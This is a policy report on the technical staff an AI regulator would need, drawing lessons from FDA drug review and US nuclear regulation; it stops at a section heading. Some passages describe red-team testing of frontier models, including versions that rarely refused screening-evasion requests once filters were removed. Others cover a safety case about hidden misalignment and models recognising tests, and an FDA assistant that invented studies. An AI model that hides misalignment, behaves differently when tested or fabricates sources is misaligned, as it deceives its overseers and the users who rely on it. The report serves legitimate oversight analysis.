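# Government technical capacity for AI regulation: what staff a regulator needs, and what nuclear and drug regulators show

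## Why would an AI regulator need its own scientists?

Governments regulate many products that few of their own officials could build. Before a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, physicians and statisticians at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review its trial results. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly review reactor designs. An agency's technical capacity is the staff, tools, computing power, access and money that let it judge such evidence for itself.

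Artificial intelligence now raises the same need. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and write reports on the results, which governments have begun to request. Much of the expertise needed to judge those reports is still in private industry, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *From Principles to Rules* (2024).

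### A claim about a new model

Anthropic judges its models against a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised experts otherwise needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tested the model and concluded that it did not cross the threshold. Suppose a government official has to decide whether to accept that conclusion.

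The official would find no single score to compare with a threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, found that most of the conclusion rests on red-teaming, in which people try to get a model's help with a harmful task and then judge how good the help was. Mythos 5.1 fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical guidance. To check those verdicts, someone in the agency would have to read the exchanges and tell correct advice about a pathogen from advice that only sounds correct. That takes a domain scientist, a specialist in the field where the harm would occur (here a virologist or a chemist), rather than a machine learning specialist.

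How close a model comes to a threshold also matters. Anthropic's test report *Claude Fable 5* also covers the earlier Mythos 5, which it places below CB-2 as well, but it calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes. The official would want to know whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross.

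Anthropic may well be right about Mythos 5.1, but an official with no biologist to ask cannot tell. The company knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry.

A numerical threshold would not remove the problem. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it supplies only to organisations it has approved. One of its tests covers dangerous biological knowledge, with 80% as the indicative threshold for what OpenAI calls High capability. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored 78.3% when refusals earned no credit and 85.0% when they counted as correct answers. OpenAI uses the second method to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide, and it kept the High rating. A company could have published only the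 first score, which is accurate but falls below the threshold.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (learned parameters) as OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. Yet Astra scored 63.3% on that test, 15 points lower than Rosalind, and refused 29.2% of the questions, compared with Rosalind's 9.4%. Testers use prompts, tools, computing time or further training to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. An official who has never done this would have little reason to suspect that 63.3% understates what Astra can do.

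### What a developer hands over

A safety submission is the evidence a company gives a regulator to show that a product is safe enough. For a frontier model, it can include four kinds of document, which overlap a good deal.

In a system card, the developer reports its tests and safeguards for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers training data, tests of useful abilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards, and includes eight tests in biology. Such tests often use a harmless substitute for the real danger. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights an example from the card of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in which an outside group, Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. It takes a microbiologist to judge how far success in this test would carry over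 to a dangerous organism.

A developer's safety framework is its standing policy for all its models. It sets the danger thresholds, the safeguards required at each, and who makes the decisions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, has headings for monitoring after release, outside assessors and the allocation of responsibility. Any careful official can check that a framework covers these topics, but it is harder to judge whether a threshold is set where the danger begins.

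A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's August risk report is structured this way. Its first part makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Under the third, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour and which the company has missed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker sub-claims, rating the danger "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists a possible shared weakness among its own limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A person needs to know how the tests work to judge how much that would damage the argument.

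The model report comes from European law. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives them one voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all the relevant test results, explain how it scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also leave a safety margin for, among other things, the chance that its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

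Some statements in these documents need only an attentive reader. Others need a specialist.

| Statement in the submission | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|
| The report contains every part that the rules require | A checklist |
| An outside group tested the model | A phone call for the fact; a tester's experience to judge whether the group had enough access and time |
| The model scored below the threshold | Someone who has run such tests and knows how scoring, refusals and weak elicitation lower a result |
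| The threshold marks the start of serious danger | A domain scientist |
| The safeguards stop misuse | People who can try to break them |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Political judgement, once specialists have established how large the risk is |

### Taking someone's word

An agency that cannot check a statement has to rely on someone who can. It can delegate, which means letting the company's own employees, or a private body, make findings on its behalf. A government may choose this openly and supervise it well, but it can also start delegating without deciding to. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses outside testers. The company pays the testers, who choose their own methods, but its own experts then rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. An official who treated such a report as an independent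 finding would be unintentionally delegating to Google DeepMind.

Long reliance of this kind could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the interests of the regulated industry over those of the public. Capture can happen without bribes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that it often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in complex technical fields, where officials find it hard not to defer to people who know more.

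### Three forms of regulation

How much skill an agency needs depends on what the law requires it to do. Medicines and reactors, for example, can't be marketed until an agency approves them. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discuss similar licences for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and would reserve them for the highest-risk activities. Requiring approval before sale demands the most from staff, because the agency must reach its own view of every submission. Slow or unsure reviewers hold up safe products along with dangerous ones.

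The EU relies on reporting duties with later enforcement, so a developer files its evidence and releases the model without waiting for an answer. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. It goes to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An agency like this can choose which reports to examine, so it can manage with fewer staff than a licensing body. But those staff need the same expertise, because a company facing a recall will send its own scientists to contest the agency's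 case. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked the Commission for many more technical staff.

Voluntary testing is the form of oversight with the least legal power. A developer lets a public body test its model, but the body cannot demand access or block the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has no regulation to enforce. Such a body does not need inspectors or enforcement lawyers, and it does not have to judge a whole submission. But its testers have to be about as good as the developer's own, or they will find nothing the developer missed.

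### A ladder of checking

An agency can check a submission more or less deeply, whatever the legal form. The steps run roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Read the submission. The official looks for missing parts and for conclusions that outrun the evidence. A generalist gets some way here.
2. Question it. The agency asks how the company scored refusals, which tools the model had, what happened in the runs that failed. Under the EU code the AI Office can demand a larger set of random samples. Somebody has to know what to ask for.
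3. Re-analyse the data. The agency takes the company's raw results and does the sums again. A statistician could recompute the GPT-Rosalind-6 score under either rule for refusals, or work out how much weight to put on OpenAI's Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict experimental outcomes. As Turner records, it draws on 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
4. Repeat the test. The agency runs the company's test itself, for which it needs the questions, the model and computing power. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered one biology score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the first figure came from a run with web search switched on, while the models in the comparison had none. A repeat under equal conditions would catch that sort of slip.
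5. Run a new test. The agency looks for something that the company did not measure, which takes people who can design an experiment as well as run one.
6. Inspect the site. Some claims concern the company's conduct: that it monitors its staff's use of the model, say, or guards the weights against theft. Nobody can verify these by putting questions to the model. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The skill needed here is closer to a security engineer's than to a machine-learning researcher's.

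Steps 3 to 5 are forms of confirmatory analysis, a calculation or test that the regulator runs itself to check the company's result.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the best recent example of step 5, though no government took part. Outside biosecurity specialists received early access to the model on 26 October 2026, including versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was confined to a second layer of defence. The testers found it before the public release on 17 November, and finished their report four days before that date, 18 days after first getting access.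 An agency that began recruiting scientists when the model arrived would have missed the whole testing period.

### Can a government agency do this?

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a regulator without enough expertise would know much less than the companies it oversees, making regulatory capture more likely and meaningful enforcement rarer. They say governments should therefore make it a priority to attract people who know frontier AI. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so this call for scrutiny comes partly from inside the industry. They also suggest waiting periods before officials may join companies they oversaw, and concede that even a well-staffed regulator can strengthen incumbents.

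Ball starts from the same asymmetry but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from AI companies and from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers and doctors. He also doubts that it would have the means to do its job. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he thinks overseeing AI will require using AI. Congress may also fail to fund the regulator adequately. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. Despite support from both parties, it lacks the money to enforce them properly and runs on outdated computers. Companies may also hesitate to share commercial secrets with an office that can punish them. He proposes that government authorise competing private bodies to do the oversight instead.

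Ball is more cautious about hiring than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may hurt government more than private bodies, but he grants that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. He doesn't list recruitment among the problems unique to government. He instead doubts whether a government will equip and fund such people year after year.

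Schuett and colleagues argue that judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate is much easier than writing those practices, and that an agency can borrow outside experts while it builds up its own. That would reduce the number of scientists a regulator has to find, but it would not answer Ball's point about the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose difficulty was money.

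## How does the US drug regulator check a company's evidence?

The FDA is a long-running test of whether a government will keep paying for scientists who can check a company's work. Its drug centre, which reviews most new medicines, employed just over 6,000 people at the end of 2024, according to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data*, and fewer than 4,900 a year later. Drug companies now pay for much of the reviewing, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines.

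### How the FDA got its scientists

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold an early antibacterial drug as a syrup made with diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the syrup's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and no law required it to test for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the syrup only because the label called it an elixir, which meant a solution in alcohol, but it contained no alcohol.

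The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. A reviewer who wanted more time had to find something missing from the application.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had just joined the FDA when she received the application for thalidomide in September 1960. Doctors in Europe were already prescribing it as a sedative, and the William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell it in America. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the evidence thin. Many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than the results of trials. She told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period, and she did so again each time the company resubmitted it. In early 1961 she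 read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She then asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and the company had none.

That November, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. Kelsey knew enough to see that the evidence didn't support the claim of safety, and the law let her wait, though she hadn't discovered the birth defects or run any experiments of her own. The law also had a large gap. While she was still asking questions, Merrell legally gave American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for "investigational" use.

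Congress closed that gap in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. They gave the FDA control over human trials and required its explicit approval for a new drug, so a company could no longer proceed just because the agency hadn't objected. They also required proof from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. Judging such proof takes people who understand trial design, so the agency had to hire statisticians as well as doctors.

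The new standard also applied to the thousands of drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency had far too few physicians to re-examine them, so in 1966 it contracted the work out to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy set up 30 panels of outside specialists, which took about three years to judge some 16,000 claims about what the drugs could do. The Academy could not take a product off the market, so the FDA then had to turn the panels' verdicts into legal decisions, often against companies that fought back. It was still doing so in the 1980s, and it eventually found roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

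The law also led companies to learn more about their own products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the agency with organising a field of expertise, because to sell a drug, firms had to pay for research into how it worked.

### One application, step by step

Most of the contact between a company and the FDA happens before the company applies. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the agency received more than 5,000 meeting requests under its prescription-drug programme, compared with 157 original applications, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. Many of these meetings concern the design of trials. A company can also submit its plan for a trial and ask for a formal assessment within 45 days. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage, because a trial's design can't be changed once the trial is over.

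The company then files a new drug application, which has to show that the drug is safe and effective. The application covers chemistry, manufacturing, pharmacology and trial results. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review.

A team divides up the work, and its members write their own assessments:

- A physician judges whether the benefit matters to patients and reads the records of those who died or fell seriously ill.
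- A statistician checks whether the trial supports the claimed effect.
- A clinical pharmacologist studies how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and whether the dose is right.
- A toxicologist looks in the animal studies for harms that a short human trial would miss, such as cancer.
- A chemist examines the ingredients and the manufacturing process.

The company submits its data for each patient in a standard electronic format, along with its conclusions, so the regulator's statistician can redo the analysis. Suppose a company gives 500 patients a drug and 500 a placebo, and 100 patients drop out of the drug group but only 20 out of the placebo group. The company reports that, among patients who finished treatment, 60% recovered on the drug (240 of 400) and 50% on placebo (240 of 480). If the statistician counts every dropout as a failure, the recovery rate is 48% in both groups and the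 drug shows no benefit. Both calculations are correct, so someone has to find out why the patients left before deciding which one to rely on. An official would likewise have to find out why an AI model refused a question before scoring the refusal.

The FDA also checks whether the data are true, which re-analysis cannot show. It sends inspectors to some of the clinics that ran the trial, often ones that enrolled many patients or produced unusual results. They compare the patients' medical records with what the company submitted. If a clinic's records look unreliable, the statistician can repeat the analysis without its patients to see whether the result holds. Other inspectors visit the factory where the drug is made.

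When an application raises a hard question, the FDA may put it to an advisory committee of outside specialists. The company and the FDA's reviewers both present their analyses, usually in public, and the committee votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

A senior official then signs the decision. For a drug with a new active ingredient, this is normally the head of an office, who outranks the reviewers and can disagree with them in writing. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing the problems, which the company may fix before resubmitting. According to preliminary figures for applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round. After an approval, the FDA publishes the team's reviews, so outsiders can see who objected and why.

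The AI Now Institute points out that the agency's power drops sharply once a product is on the market, which makes the review more important.

### Europe asks the company to do the sums

Unlike the US regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has few reviewers of its own and draws on the staff of national agencies. Two countries lead the review of each application, a committee of all the member states makes a recommendation, and the European Commission grants the licence.

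These assessors have traditionally worked from the company's own study reports and analyses. If they doubt a result, they send written questions, and the company runs the further calculations. In the hypothetical trial above, a good European assessor would ask the company to count dropouts as failures, and would probably get the right answer. But the assessor has to think of the question first, whereas an American statistician with the data can try twenty variations in an afternoon and may find a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

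In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies submit patient-level data for about ten applications, to test whether having the data improves or speeds up assessments. The older method has not obviously harmed European patients, and the EMA has sometimes been stricter than the FDA. But the older method depends on companies answering honestly, and on someone else being able to check if they don't.

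### Fees and deadlines

In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). Reviews slowed as the agency added checks after thalidomide and other failures. By 1991 the average review took 33 months. Patients' groups, especially those for people with AIDS, joined the drug companies in demanding faster decisions.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines for its reviews. In fiscal 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to file an application that included clinical data, and about $400,000 a year for each approved product. The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the deadline is six months after the 60-day filing period ends if the drug has priority status, and ten months if it does not.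 The ten-month deadline was originally twelve months.

The average review time had fallen to 19 months by 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. That is longer than the deadline because the deadline covers only one round of review, and many applications need more than one. The FDA estimates that the median time to approval in fiscal 2025 was 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. A median and an average are not directly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain it.

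The drug centre's staff grew over the same period, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Their statistical model also links larger staffs to faster approvals. Fees made much of the growth in staff possible. The Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, found in *FDA* (2026) that fees accounted for most of the growth in the whole agency's funding between 2008 and 2024.

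A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Companies instead gain influence when the fee programme is renewed, which Congress has to do every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the fees will pay for and how fast the agency will work. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. An agency that depends on such an agreement to pay its scientists has a strong reason to meet the agreed deadlines.

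### Do deadlines let unsafe drugs through?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thought this pressure might do harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared what happened on the market to drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline and to drugs it approved at other times. If reviewers were rushing, the first group should have had more withdrawals and more new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label.

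They found that 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline later had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli set out the agency's objections in a letter to the journal.

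Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, and said the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures, given in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With numbers this small, four or five missing warnings matter a good deal. Only 28% of the drugs count as near a deadline, which is odd because Throckmorton put the vast majority there. The two sides may have differed in how they counted drugs that needed several rounds of review.

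The follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues examined the question in two parts, starting with the timing of approval for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. In the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate fell almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

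They then studied the safety of 337 drugs from the fee era. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The comparison accounted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of similar drugs and the company's experience. The team suspected that the problems arose late in the review, when staff should be settling the label's warnings and planning how to manage the risks.

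Nardinelli, writing with Schick and Lanthier, disagreed again in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

A drug with an awkward side effect, for instance, probably takes longer to review, so it would be more likely both to reach the deadline and to have safety problems even if nobody rushed. The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is strong. Throckmorton's remark supports it, and the median approval times for 2025 fall exactly where the deadlines do, if one adds the 60-day filing period. The evidence that bunching harms patients is much weaker, but Carpenter's practical advice doesn't depend entirely on it. The Psychiatric Times quotes his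 team's view that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

### The cost of caution

A regulator can also harm people by rejecting a useful drug or approving it late. These victims are harder to see, because nobody can name the patients who would have lived if the drug had arrived sooner. The Mercatus Center, which favours lighter regulation, argues that strict standards deprive patients of useful drugs now and discourage companies from developing new ones.

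The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic version of this case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and he blamed the law for the shortfall. He also found little evidence that it had kept ineffective drugs from patients. He estimated that consumers lost as much from the law as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

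Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and some of the missing drugs may have been minor variations that nobody needed. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tried to separate the law's effect from these other causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Drug research became less productive in both countries, which an American law can't explain, but productivity fell further in the United States. So regulation probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman thought.

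Most of the loss that Peltzman described comes from the legal standard, because trials that can prove a drug works are slow and expensive however good the reviewers are. The wait for the agency's answer is a separate problem, which more experts can help reduce. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew. The estimate of the benefit is generous because it assumes that the fees caused the whole speed-up. Even so, the worst delays came when the agency had fewer reviewers, which is evidence against blaming them on expert staff.

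### When the leadership disagrees

Reviewers can do their work correctly and still be overruled. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial looked positive, because patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

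FDA staff then worked unusually closely with Biogen to interpret the results. The clinical reviewers and the head of the neuroscience office found the positive trial persuasive, but the statistical reviewer re-analysed the data and concluded that there was not enough evidence that the drug worked. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

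The FDA still approved aducanumab in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness if an indirect measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not considered approval on that basis, and three of its members resigned. A congressional investigation later described the approval process as "rife with irregularities".

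The agency's leaders had a reasonable case for approving the drug. Patients with a fatal disease had seen no new kind of treatment for almost two decades, and many were willing to take the risk. How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political judgement, and some of the agency's own scientists supported approval. But the leaders had changed the grounds for approval after losing the argument on the original ones.

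The statistician's work still had an effect, because the FDA published it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and some large hospitals would not give it to patients. The AI Now Institute calls insurers and doctors a second line of defence when the regulator has not been rigorous enough. The EMA's committee recommended against the drug in December 2021, even though the agency usually relies on companies' analyses. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

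### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the FDA dismissed about 700 employees, some of whom reviewed medical devices, and on 1 April the government fired about 3,500 more. Others retired or took payments to leave. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the cuts had not affected scientists, reviewers or inspectors. In May he told senators that "the trains are running on time", according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

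The FDA's own figures for the drug centre show what happened to its total staff:

| Fiscal year | Staff at start | Joined | Left | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,482 | 658 | 355 | 5,785 |
| 2024 | 5,785 | 546 | 287 | 6,044 |
| 2025 | 6,044 | 126 | 1,219 | 4,951 |
| 2026, first quarter | 4,951 | 46 | 109 | 4,888 |

The drug centre lost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025, and the smaller centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 16%. These counts include support staff, so they don't show whether Makary was right about reviewers. Hiring also almost stopped. The drug centre took on 102 people in the last three months of 2024 and only 24 in the following nine. It was hiring again by early 2026, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave* found that it was still losing people faster than it replaced them.

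Across the whole FDA, 3,859 people left in 2025 and another 473 in the first weeks of 2026, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’* (2026). Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA, wrote in a letter to the GAO that the workforce was down by almost 22% by April 2026. He adds that the agency had set out to hire 3,200 reviewers and investigators but had hired only 350 by May.

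User fees did not protect the jobs they funded, even though payroll spending from prescription-drug fees rose from $918 million in fiscal 2024 to $972 million in fiscal 2025. When the companies asked why spending had risen, the FDA explained that it had used some of the fee money, which companies pay for reviews, to cover severance and unused leave. Pallone has asked the GAO whether this was legal.

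Review times have so far held up. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications it received in fiscal 2024. By 30 September 2025 it was meeting eight of ten for those it received in fiscal 2025, and missing the other two because of one late decision in each. But most of the 2025 applications were still undecided. The agency had decided only four of 30 standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients, so its 100% record in that category means very little. Reviewers had also begun work on many of the 2025 decisions before the cuts. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a consultancy's summary of an analysis by Endpoints News, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the agency now has much less margin for error.

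Strain might show up first in work with softer deadlines. In fiscal 2025 the FDA sent 85% of its written replies to one common type of meeting request on time, short of its 90% goal. The cuts may not be the cause, because the agency had also missed several procedural goals the year before.

The agency hopes that AI will make up for some of the loss. In June 2025 it gave staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write database code, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. In July, CNN reported that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies. Staff can choose whether to use it, and reviewers who have to check every reference may not save much time. Review times held steady in 2025, but this does not show that Elsa works, since the remaining staff may have worked longer hours.

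The FDA was struggling to keep drug-factory inspectors before the 2025 staff cuts. It hired 105 between 2022 and 2024 but lost about as many, which left it with around 230, according to GAO figures that ProPublica cites. About a third of them lacked the experience to inspect a foreign factory alone. The cuts then removed support staff, including people who booked the inspectors' travel, and the agency had to rehire some of them. The GAO says the FDA has done fewer inspections in recent years, but the GAO could not yet measure how much the cuts contributed. In March 2026 the FDA told the GAO that it was filling vacancies, but new inspectors take two to three years to train fully.

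## How does the US nuclear regulator check a reactor design?

Engineers at the NRC mostly have to judge accidents that have never happened, whereas an FDA reviewer can study what happened to patients who took a drug. A company that wants to sell a reactor must show that the core would stay cool if a large pipe broke. Nobody will test this by breaking a pipe in a working plant, so the company calculates the answer and supports it with experiments on components and scale models. The NRC can simulate the same accident with its own computer models and see whether it gets a similar result.

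It inherited much of this expertise from an agency that developed reactors and regulated them at the same time.

### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and required the AEC to promote the new industry and protect the public from it. The AEC owned the national laboratories, where many of the country's reactor specialists worked. It therefore started out knowing more than the companies it regulated, an advantage no AI regulator has today.

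The AEC was more expert than independent. Walker and Wellock (2010), two of the NRC's own historians, write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC put its military and promotional work first and slowly lost credibility on safety. In 1956, for example, a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside specialists, doubted its safety, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. The following year Congress made the committee permanent by law and made its reports on applications public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

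The AEC also ran short of reviewers. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, up from four in 1965. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. The average review for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months. Reviews had also become harder because companies were designing plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts but had no experience running one much larger than 200.

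### The cooling hearings

For years the AEC had treated the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, as the last defence. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if the normal coolant escapes. The AEC had little experimental evidence that these systems worked. It planned to get some from LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho, but the project fell years behind and the AEC moved some of the project's funding to developing a new type of reactor.

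In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the new water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC's calculation methods had not predicted the result, and companies were using such methods to show that their plants were safe.

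The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside group, attacked the criteria as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings.

The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the critics' side, list the participants as the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. A board of AEC employees presided. The citizens' groups had no laboratories, but they could question the AEC's experts in public. Several of those experts disagreed with their employer.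 Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned against the interim criteria before the AEC adopted them. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes Daniel Ford telling the hearing in August 1972 that he found it "personally astonishing" how many people departed from the official position.

The advisory committee stayed out of the argument and told the AEC's chairman that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports (ACRS, 1972). This made it harder for lawyers to use one member's views against another's, but it also hid any disagreement within the committee.

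In December 1973 the AEC issued final rules that lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The rules also specified how companies should calculate that temperature. Critics had sued to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, but they lost in 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

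LOFT began tests with a nuclear core in 1978. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculation method had predicted. The dissenting scientists had been right that the AEC could not support its claims in 1971, but the cooling systems worked better than many of them had feared. The AEC might have avoided most of the dispute by paying for the experiment on time.

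### A research office in law

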